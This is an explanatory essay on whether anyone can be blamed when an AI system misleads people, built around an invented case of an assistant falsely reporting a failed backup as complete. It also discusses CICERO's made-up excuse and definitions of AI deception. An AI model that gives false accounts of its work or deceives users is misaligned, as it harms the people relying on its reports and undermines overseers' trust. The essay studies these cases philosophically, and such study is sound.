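# The responsibility gap and AI deception

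## What blame requires and what counts as deception

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm or wrong seems to call for someone to blame, but no one meets the conditions for blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create such gaps, because people have too little control over what the machines go on to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can raise this problem when they write something that leaves people with a false belief. The system may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame, and the people who built it may have neither intended nor foreseen that particular falsehood. Whether anyone is to blame then depends on what blame requires and what counts as deceiving someone.

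The backup case, an invented example, illustrates the difficulty. A bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to copy her clients' files to a remote server before she wipes an old laptop. The copying fails, and the backup program's log ends with an error. The assistant tells her that the backup is complete. She wipes the laptop and loses the files. One company, the designer, trained and released the assistant's underlying model. Another, the deployer, sells accounting software and built the model into the product she uses. Nobody at either company knew about her backup or wanted her to believe anything false.

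### Four senses of "responsible"

The bookkeeper who asks who is responsible for her lost files could be asking any of four things.

She might be asking what caused the loss. The assistant's message did, at least in part, just as an icy step can cause a broken wrist. She might instead be asking who is blameworthy, meaning whom she could fittingly resent or censure. Nobody resents a step, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. Or she might be asking who has to answer for what happened, meaning who owes her an explanation and an account of what will change. A head teacher answers to parents for the mistake of a substitute she has never met, even if she has done nothing wrong herself. Finally, she might be asking who is liable, meaning whom the law requires to compensate her or bear a penalty, with or without personal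 fault.

Blameworthiness and legal liability can each exist without the other. A man who skips his friend's wedding out of laziness is blameworthy, but no court will make him pay. An employer may have to pay for a crash its driver caused, even if it chose the driver carefully and trained him well. In practice people mix these senses of responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes responsibility as a concept that overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. The responsibility gap concerns blameworthiness. Even if the software firm settles its liability by compensating the bookkeeper in full, she can still wonder whether anyone deserves her anger.

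### The conditions of blame

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for a person to be open to praise or blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls them individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

The control condition requires that the person could have chosen or prevented what happened. A driver whose newly serviced brakes fail on a hill has an excuse, because she could not have stopped the car. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts about what they were doing. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with a walnut allergy has an excuse if she never told him about it. He loses the excuse if she mentioned the allergy in her reply to the invitation and he didn't bother to read the reply. The phrase "should have known" is important in arguments about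 AI, because designers often don't know what their systems will do and the dispute is over whether their ignorance is excusable.

Both conditions assume that the candidate for blame is a moral agent, a being that can have duties and be blamed for breaching them. A two-year-old who deliberately drops a phone into the bath may know that it will sink, but her parents don't blame her the way they would blame an adult, because she isn't yet a moral agent.

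Computers made these conditions hard to apply well before machine learning was common. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing traces the overdoses to software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because many of those people could have acted differently, so there may be plenty of blame, even if it is divided among them and hard to trace.

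The same entry retells an older puzzle about knowledge. A programmer experimenting with a computer worm, a program that copies itself, released it on the internet, where it multiplied far faster than he expected. Worms were almost unknown then, but today nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse. What a person should have known depends partly on what people in their trade have already seen go wrong, and people are quickly gaining that experience with AI systems.

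### Deception as something intended

The dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out, it would mean that a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. It would also mean that Steffi deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects one on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and accidental ones. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The attempt must succeed, but it doesn't have to involve a false statement, or any statement. For example, a householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as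 though for a holiday.

Some philosophers want to loosen the definition in ways that matter for machines. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's version of the definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. Under this version, no one would have to show that an AI system believes the opposite of what it says, but they would still have to show that it intended to deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further and allowed for unintentional deception. A definition without intention therefore existed for humans decades before the question arose for chatbots, though it has remained a minority view.

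The case that an AI system can satisfy the traditional definition is that attributing beliefs and goals to it can explain its behaviour. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) draws on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. After a ten-minute outage, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain the reply by a goal of winning through other players' trust. That explanation is natural, but a program that has learned from human conversation might produce the same excuse merely because people do.

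Sceptics emphasise that possibility. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a paper still in progress, surveys their arguments. One is that language models are unstable in ways that fit badly with having settled beliefs. Some critics see the models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns from their training text. Others see them as playing a role, in which case the beliefs and desires belong to the character and not to the model.

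There is also evidence from inside the models, which may eventually matter more than either side's intuitions. Researchers feed a model many true and false statements, record its internal activations (the numbers that its intermediate layers compute), and train a simpler program to predict from them whether each statement was true. If the predictions are accurate, the activation pattern is a candidate for a belief. Under one proposed standard, which Thormann takes from Herrmann and Levinstein, such patterns count as beliefs only if they are accurate, cohere with one another, take a similar form across many subjects, and the model uses them to produce its answers. Intentions are even harder to establish. Researchers have found comparable patterns for goals, but philosophers dispute whether these amount to intentions.

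Some researchers apply the traditional definition anyway. Wu, Du and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, define deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. By this definition, the assistant in the backup case deceived the bookkeeper only if it had something that amounted to a belief that the copying had failed and something that amounted to an intention that she think otherwise. The message on her screen would be the same whether or not it had them.

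### Deception as an effect on the hearer

Other researchers define deception by how a system's outputs affect people's beliefs, and make no claim about the system's mental states. This is behavioural deception, and there are several definitions of it.

Park and colleagues say a system deceives when it systematically leads people to believe falsehoods in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidents. The outcome is usually something that training rewarded, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

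In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) counts a system as capable of deception if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then grades systems that meet this minimum on five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. The account does not need to assume that a system has mental states, because Dung ascribes a goal to a system wherever doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour.

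*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the most exact test. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has been given all the available information relevant to the question and has had adequate time to think it over. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the probability she assigns to "yes" and the probability she would assign to it under those conditions.

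In the backup case, suppose that before the assistant reports, the bookkeeper has no idea whether the copying worked, so her confidence that a backup exists is 0.5. The report raises it to 0.9. If she had read the log, which has an error on its last line, her confidence would have been about 0.02.

- Distance before the report: |0.5 − 0.02| = 0.48
- Distance after the report: |0.9 − 0.02| = 0.88

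The distance has grown, so the statement is deceptive. For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured from the informed belief, the divergence here grows from about 0.60 to about 2.16 (using natural logarithms), so the statement still counts as deceptive. Exaggeration can also be deceptive under this test. If the log had been inconclusive, the informed confidence might have been 0.6. A report that raised her confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 would then have moved it in the right direction but still have been deceptive, because the distance would have grown from 0.1 to 0.3.

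Tarsney has in mind information available to humanity at large, such as what is on the public internet. The calculation extends the test to records that the hearer could have opened herself, such as the log on her laptop, which seems to be in its spirit. Tarsney deliberately bases the standard on what this hearer would endorse, without assuming that she would reason well. He wants to keep AI systems from steering people towards whatever their developers or regulators think true, for instance by hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are safe. As a result, a true statement can count as deceptive if it is made to someone whom no amount of reading would have convinced. This problem hardly arises when the evidence is a plain error message in a log.

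### Does a mistake count?

Thormann objects that behavioural definitions can't reliably tell deception from error. For example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on a Monday she tells John that it is Tuesday. He mocks her, which she hates, so she convinces him by showing him the phone. Mary is mistaken and hasn't deceived John, but her statement satisfies Tarsney's test because it moves him away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information. It also satisfies Dung's, because his false belief serves her goal of not looking foolish. In Thormann's parallel case for machines, a language model has absorbed forum posts claiming that a seahorse emoji exists, represents the claim internally as true, and persuades a user of it by linking to one of the posts.

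His own definition again requires inner states, though less demanding ones than those of human psychology. A "g-belief" is any state whose function is to guide behaviour according to how things are, and a "g-desire" is any state whose function is to steer behaviour towards some result. The two must be able to combine in different ways to produce different behaviour. Even a thermostat has both, but only about temperature. A system strategically deceives someone when it causes them to have a false belief, g-believes that the truth is otherwise, and acts as it does because it g-desires that they have the false belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it. A thermostat can't do this because it has no states about what anyone else believes.

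The verdicts on the backup case depend on the reason for the false report, which the story so far leaves open. The assistant may have misread the log just this once. Or the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred cheerful reports of finished work, so it learned to report success whatever the log showed.

| Definition | The assistant misread the log once | Training rewarded reports of success, true or false |
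|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Not deception | Deception only if the assistant believed the copying had failed and intended to hide it |
| Park and colleagues | Not deception | Deception |
| Dung (minimum for the capacity) | Not enough to show it | Enough, if the reports earned reward because users believed them |
| Tarsney | Deceptive statement | Deceptive statement |
| Thormann | Not strategic deception | Strategic deception only if the assistant had the matching g-beliefs and g-desire |

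Thormann's objection applies most strongly to Tarsney, whose test gives the same answer in both columns. But Tarsney was not analyzing the ordinary word "deception". He proposes a stricter standard for AI output than people apply to each other, and hearers need protection from confident errors too. Thormann grants that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, give a behavioural account that draws the line elsewhere. They treat a falsehood as deception when it is more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar circumstances, and measurably changes what the hearer believes and does. An investigator could test the assistant for these features by running it through several hundred failed backups and varying how much it gains from reporting success. However, their formal definition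 relies on psychology more than they suggest, because one clause compares the hearer's belief with the system's own.

The difference between the two columns matters a great deal for blame, because people do not resent an honest mistake the way they resent a lie. Tarsney sets mental states aside because a persuasive system is dangerous whatever goes on inside it, but he allows in a footnote that they may still affect whether the system is blameworthy. An investigator with the log and a few measurements could establish that the assistant's statement deceived the bookkeeper in the behavioural sense without finding anyone who meets the conditions for blame.

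## Matthias's argument and the versions that followed

Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) by explaining how people usually know whom to blame when a machine does damage. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do. An operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine does something outside the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. The operator has control because he knows what to expect, either from the operating manual or, with a candle, from common knowledge, and he is responsible because he has that control.

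Matthias accepts that some accidents are already nobody's fault, because nobody had enough control to prevent them. In his example, a NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. People don't blame the technician or anyone else, and society covers the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such accidents common as people depend on these machines more and more.

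### The premises

His argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a given case.
3. Often no human can supervise the machine while it works.
4. Society will not give such machines up.

He concludes that learning machines do some things for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

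Matthias counts knowledge as part of control, so his first premise combines the control condition with the knowledge condition. The premise about supervision rules out the obvious remedy of having a person check the machine's work. Sometimes the machine has information that the person lacks, as a car's navigation computer does, or works too fast for a person to check, as does the software that controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. In other cases supervision would cost too much, and Matthias points out that nobody would need the machines if each could have a human expert beside it.

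A critic could reply that the manufacturer at least controlled whether to sell the machine. The premise that society will keep the machines helps Matthias answer this objection. He argues that tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complicated for simple programs that someone can verify, so there may have been no safer machine to sell. This answer fails wherever a safer alternative exists, as in the backup case, where a few lines of ordinary code can check whether a log ends with an error.

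### The elevator that learns

Matthias illustrates the argument with an elevator control system in an office tower. The system learns how people move around the building and adjusts its own parameters to keep waiting and travel times short. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money.

The building's manager didn't send the elevators elsewhere, and nobody could have watched over every decision the control system made. The manufacturer has a defence too. The system has changed its own parameters since installation, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what the system did that day. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that proof wouldn't show how long a particular executive will wait on a particular morning.

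The manufacturer also cannot build a version that learns without making mistakes. If a conference takes over the 34th floor for a week, a good system will start leaving idle elevators there and stop when the conference ends. It learns what works by trial and error, and some of the trials will leave people waiting. An error in conventional engineering means that a programmer did something wrong, but Matthias argues that a machine that learns on the job cannot adapt without making errors.

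The elevator example is clear but not very troubling. People put up with long waits, and it isn't obvious that anyone wronged the executive, so there may be nothing to blame anyone for. Matthias also gives more serious examples. In one, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. In another, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist sometimes wrongly diagnoses healthy people. But the cancer program fits his argument badly. Its designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse, so they knew what kind of mistake it would make. If they are blameless, it is because they chose the less harmful kind of error and everyone knew the program's limits, which has little to do with the unpredictability of learning machines.

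### From coder to creator

Why should learning cost the programmer control? Matthias answers with a short history of programming in which control slips away by degrees.

Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, explain it to an observer and change it. Any error is the programmer's own. An expert system draws conclusions from a store of written rules. Its programmer no longer knows the order in which the software will apply the rules, but can still read them and correct a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of connection strengths, or weights, instead of readable rules. People can find out what it has learned only by giving it test cases and watching what it does, and they can't see what it has failed to learn.

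In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it continues to learn in use, even testing is unreliable, because the system keeps changing after the test. Genetic programming produces programs by variation and selection, so a machine writes the code. Autonomous agents act where their creator can't see them, and he may hear of a fault only long afterwards. By this stage, Matthias says, the programmer has turned from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Much of the control he has lost has passed to the environment, meaning the people and situations the machine learns from.

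The history supports the claim that programmers have less control than they used to, but it doesn't establish Matthias's conclusion that they have too little for anyone to blame them. He never says how much control would be enough. A dog owner has far less control over her dog than a programmer has over his code, and people still blame her if she lets it loose in a playground.

### What the footnotes concede

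Matthias puts several of his qualifications in footnotes, where they are easy to miss. In one, he says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it may be, since legal liability doesn't require fault.

He also concedes that an elevator manufacturer who doesn't properly advertise the dangers may be responsible for selling the elevators. He calls this a different point, and strictly it is, since selling a dangerous elevator isn't the same as leaving an executive on the 34th floor. But someone who has lost her files may not care much about the distinction. She can resent the designer of her AI assistant if the designer knew that it tended to report success whether or not it had succeeded, and kept quiet.

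In another footnote, Matthias considers a manufacturer that may be able to predict that 97% of its elevators will operate within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this as no useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a given machine won't err. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. A restaurant that knows one in every two hundred of its oysters is bad can't predict which diner will fall ill, but people would certainly blame it for serving the oysters. Matthias could reply that the elevators' error rate is tolerable and the oysters' isn't. But then the manufacturer is excused because it took a reasonable risk, not because it couldn't predict the particular failure. The designers of AI systems are often in the restaurant's position, because they can foresee the kind of falsehood their system will produce but not the particular instance.

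Matthias declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". He argues only that the people involved aren't responsible, so someone could accept everything he says about the elevator's manufacturer and still hold the elevator itself responsible.

### Language models that no longer learn

The elevator's manufacturer can say that the machine changed after it left the factory. The designer of a language model usually can't. It trains the model by adjusting an enormous number of parameters, and after release these normally stay the same however many people use the model. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, apply Matthias's argument to chatbots that give personal advice. They describe a model's behaviour as a function of its fixed weights, the text it receives and the procedure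 that picks each word partly at random. In symbols, the difference from the elevator looks like this:

- Elevator: action at time *t* = f(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ), after which *w*ₜ₊₁ = g(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)
- Language model: reply = f(*w*, *x*, *s*)

Here *w* stands for the parameters, *x* for the situation or text that the system faces, *r* for how well the last action turned out, and *s* for the random element. To predict what the elevator will do next month, the manufacturer would have to know everything that will happen in the building until then. To find out what the assistant tends to say about a failed backup, the designer only has to give it the log of one. The designer can repeat this test any number of times before release, with exactly the parameters that the bookkeeper's assistant will use. Matthias claims that the makers of learning machines are unable "in principle" to predict them, but for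 the designers of language models the obstacle is practical.

It is still a serious obstacle. The model remains opaque, and Matthias's remarks about neural networks apply whether or not the network has finished learning. Researchers can now partly read a model's internal states, but not well enough to predict everything it will write. A designer also cannot test every text that the model might receive. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

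Models also take in new material without changing their parameters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the memory fixed in a model's weights from the short-lived context of a conversation and from external storage that a product maintains. The context and the storage can make an assistant behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, which is a little like the elevator's learning.

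*LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding people to account for language-model products, rejects the idea of a fixed system. The companies that provide models update their weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, and deployers change the documents a model consults and how they prompt it. The system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running a week later. This is a good reason to distrust old test results, but it supports Matthias's argument less than it appears to. His elevator altered itself, whereas a deployer who rewrites an assistant's instructions chooses when to make the change and can test it on a few failed backups first.

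Bertina and Shakeri, of the company Bertix AI, think the responsibility gap still exists. They argue that nobody can explain precisely what caused a model to produce the words it did, and that responsibility is dispersed among designers, service providers, regulators and users. Dispersal alone is the problem of many hands, and people can still deserve plenty of blame in such cases. They also agree that confident falsehoods are a direct consequence of how these models work, not a marginal bug. If so, the people who build the models can hardly be surprised by the falsehoods.

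*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues from formal results that nobody can guarantee in general that rules about a model's output will be perfectly enforced. Its conclusion is nearly the opposite of Matthias's, since it holds that people who invoke this impossibility to escape responsibility are guilty of a moral failure. The formal results don't settle whether anyone is responsible in a particular case, because someone may have been able to prevent a given false report even if no one can prevent them all.

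The argument therefore applies to language models in a weaker form. Designers often can't foresee a particular falsehood because they can't test every situation, and whether this excuses them depends on which situations they did test. An odd reply to a message in a forgotten file format may be nobody's fault, but a failed backup ought to be among the first situations tested by anyone selling an assistant to bookkeepers.

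### Sparrow and the machine as a culprit

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) supplies the step that Matthias leaves out. He imagines a weapon, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may have acted to frighten onlookers. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all.

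Sparrow argues that the programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. And if the weapon learns and makes its own choices, holding the programmers responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But shells don't choose where to land, and Sparrow argues that the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame an officer who didn't control the choice.

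The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that anyone who deserves blame must also be a possible object of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. People could switch the machine off or damage it, but this would count as punishment only if its suffering mattered to them morally in the same way as a person's. If it later proved innocent, for instance, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person's life at risk.

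Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand the moral weight of what they do, and it isn't appropriate to punish them. They are more than mere tools but less than responsible agents. Sparrow thinks machines will reach this intermediate state long before they become responsible agents, if they ever do.

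Matthias thinks society will keep its learning machines and has to live with the gap, but Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to deploy autonomous weapons at all. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy.

How far Sparrow's argument applies to an assistant that misleads someone depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow insists that autonomy is more than unpredictability, though he admits that its precise nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". He allows that a merely unpredictable system may be close enough to artillery that whoever uses it is responsible for its errors, and he takes this view of the weapons that existed when he wrote. Under his argument, then, the deployer of the backup assistant escapes blame only if the assistant chose, in some robust sense, to mislead the bookkeeper, and someone would have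 to show that it did.

One of Sparrow's lesser-known examples comes closer to the bookkeeper's situation. A fighter pilot makes the final decision to fire, but relies on a computer that interprets the radar and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer's information is wrong, perhaps even "deliberately" misleading. Having a human make the final decision doesn't close the responsibility gap if the machine supplied the facts. The bookkeeper also made the final decision, since she wiped the laptop herself.

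The rule about disclosed limits fits the bookkeeper less well than it fits an army, which can test a weapon and decide where it is safe to use. A general warning that AI assistants sometimes make mistakes is hard for her to act on when the assistant then tells her plainly that the backup is complete.

### Danaher and the wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher bases his version of the argument on people's desire to punish. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, so people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. In those cases, people will still want to punish someone, but there will be no fitting target. Danaher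 calls this a retribution gap.

He supports the psychological half of the argument with evidence that people readily see agents behind events and that all human societies punish. He also cites experiments in which people punish according to what the offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. This evidence comes from wrongs between humans, so it shows that people have a strong wish to punish, but not how strongly they will want to punish a robot's manufacturer.

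Danaher separates the retribution gap from a gap in compensation. When a robot injures someone in a way no one could reasonably have foreseen, the victim may be unable to win a negligence claim. Legislators can fix this by making companies pay without proof of fault or by setting up an insurance fund, but they can't as easily supply someone who deserves the blame. Danaher allows that many people may each bear a little blame, especially when a large team built the robot. But these small shares may not add up to the gravity of the harm.

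A strict believer in retribution could object that there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this and says that the trouble lies in what frustrated people do next. They may scapegoat programmers who did nothing seriously wrong, or lose respect for a legal system that convicts no one. A company might also make its robots look human so that customers will blame the robots instead of the company. Danaher doesn't think all the consequences are bad, since the same frustration could make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. Unlike Matthias and Sparrow, he doesn't claim that the gap urgently needs filling.

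Danaher also sets a higher bar for retributive blame than for ordinary blame. It requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just carelessness. A product manager who carelessly skipped a test of the backup assistant could therefore be blameworthy without deserving punishment. Resentment is the more relevant reaction to most deceptions by AI assistants, where the loss is a few files or a wasted afternoon. Danaher's gap would matter more if a chatbot's lie led to someone's death.

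### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that writers on the subject have conflated different kinds of responsibility. Matthias's readers, for example, disagree about which kind he meant. Danaher thinks he is worried mainly about who will pay for the damage, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he is asking whom people can legitimately blame. Matthias chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together, so his text gives some support to both readings.

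They distinguish four gaps, each of which takes a different form in the backup case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is blameworthy on the basis of intention, knowledge or control | Nobody at either company wanted or foresaw the false report, and each employee can plausibly say that they couldn't have prevented it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The bookkeeper asks the deployer's support desk why its assistant misled her, and nobody there understands the assistant well enough to say |
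| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | There is no such gap as the case stands, but there would be if she kept a town council's accounts and the council couldn't explain to residents how it lost their records |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The product manager cares about fast, friendly replies and has never thought of accurate reports as her concern |

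Discussions of this subject usually concern the culpability gap, which can exist without the others. The companies might fully explain how the false report came about, and it might still be nobody's fault. Conversely, the support desk may have no explanation even though one of the designer's engineers behaved disgracefully.

Gaps in accountability also have causes that have nothing to do with learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention companies that keep the workings of their systems secret to protect their business, which leaves users as ignorant as they would be if the systems were inscrutable. They also describe discretion in government moving from officials who meet citizens to software engineers and data analysts, often at private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks, who reported that contractors for some American states couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in the systems that allocated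 welfare benefits. When a contractor won't explain, an order to disclose could close the gap. None of the four gaps is specific to speech, but other writers have described separate gaps for statements that no one can answer for.

Unlike the other gaps, the gap in active responsibility is forward-looking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into cases where people don't recognise an obligation and cases where they recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to meet it, perhaps because a superior is pressing them. Neither is necessarily an excuse, since a lack of active responsibility is sometimes itself the fault. If the product manager should have realised that accurate reports were her concern, her failure to realise it is a reason to blame her, and the culpability gap in the backup case closes.

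Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist", someone who thinks the gap is new and intractable, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) repeats the label. The label is a little unfair, because Matthias says that traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't bridge the gap but then calls for changes in moral practice and legislation that would address it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection that the gap isn't wholly new is stronger. Companies and bureaucracies produced harms without clear culprits long before machines could learn, and even a system that doesn't learn can be part of a network too complicated for any one person to foresee its failures.

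### An unknown culprit and no culprit

A complicated network can make it hard to identify a guilty person, as well as excuse innocent ones. *AI and Moral Responsibility*, from the website AI Futures, warns against confusing a responsibility gap with difficulty in establishing who is responsible. When a court convicts an innocent person, the police may have mishandled the investigation, or the prosecutor may have knowingly presented misleading evidence. Even if it is hard to find out which happened, someone is responsible. The page's definition of a gap blurs this distinction, because it requires someone to be responsible whom nobody can hold to account. A known embezzler who has fled abroad would fit that definition, whereas Matthias is concerned with cases in which nobody is responsible.

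*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", which, as their names suggest, treat problems of knowledge and problems of control separately.

There are also intermediate cases, in which individuals bear some responsibility for a harm, but on leading theories their shares together fall short of what the harm seems to demand. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys examples from outside AI, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash. Danaher's problem of fragments of blame that don't add up can therefore arise without robots.

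Any of these could explain the bookkeeper's loss. Perhaps an engineer at the company that designed the assistant saw the false reports in testing and deleted the results, and nobody has found out. In that case there is a culprit, and better records would identify him. Perhaps four people each skipped a small check, so there is some blame, but less than her loss seems to call for. Or perhaps everyone tested what a sensible person would test, and the assistant failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect. Only this last case is a responsibility gap in the full sense, and further investigation cannot close it. Some philosophers doubt that such cases ever occur, and Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

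The bookkeeper can't tell which of these explanations is true from what she can see. In his elevator example, Matthias could stipulate that the manufacturer was unable to predict or prevent the delay. For a real system, someone has to establish that, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies that would most like it to be true.

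## Can the machine be blamed?

Matthias argued only that the people around a learning machine aren't responsible for what it does. If the machine deserved the blame, there would be no gap. The assistant told the bookkeeper that her backup was complete, so it is a natural target for her anger. Philosophers who think her anger would be misplaced say that the assistant has no intentions of its own, that it feels nothing, or that remorse and punishment make no sense for it. They mostly doubt that it is a moral agent, and they can still accept that it had access to the log and could have produced a different message.

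### Sampling and choosing

Sampling is the procedure, usually partly random, that picks each token of a language model's reply from the probabilities the model assigns. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this process leaves no room for responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have "intrinsic intentionality" and be able to take its actions as its own.
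3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility needs.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers call the way a thought is about something "intentionality". If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about the dog and means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He compares a person who deliberately deceives someone, and so expresses a commitment, with one who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure. The comparison suggests that a model lacks control as well as moral agency.

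Keshet's argument depends on the claim that nothing a model produces means anything to the model. One of his reasons is that a model trained on text defines words only by other words and never connects them to the world. Sampling matters little to the argument, despite the paper's title. A company can remove the randomness by setting the procedure to pick the most probable token every time, and Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen anything.

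A functionalist would object that an internal state counts as a belief if it plays the right role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and research on models' internal activations hasn't settled whether their states play the right role. Keshet also describes models learning to predict the next token but leaves out the later training on people's ratings, and that training may be why the assistant wrote "complete". Writing what has earned approval falls well short of a commitment, but it resembles pursuing a goal more than a seizure does.

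He is more persuasive about ownership. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without treating either view as binding. People contradict themselves too, but someone who is shown the contradiction has a position to defend or give up. If the bookkeeper opens a new conversation the next morning, the assistant may have no record of its report, and it has no position on the report to defend or give up.

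Keshet adds that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but this doesn't follow from his argument. If the machine isn't responsible, perhaps nobody is, which is the situation Matthias describes.

### Whose objective a false report serves

Even if a model has something like intentions, misleading the user may not be one of them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is a plan to trade and conceal it. Anyone judging by that output would call the system deceitful, but its decision to conceal did not depend on its decision to trade.

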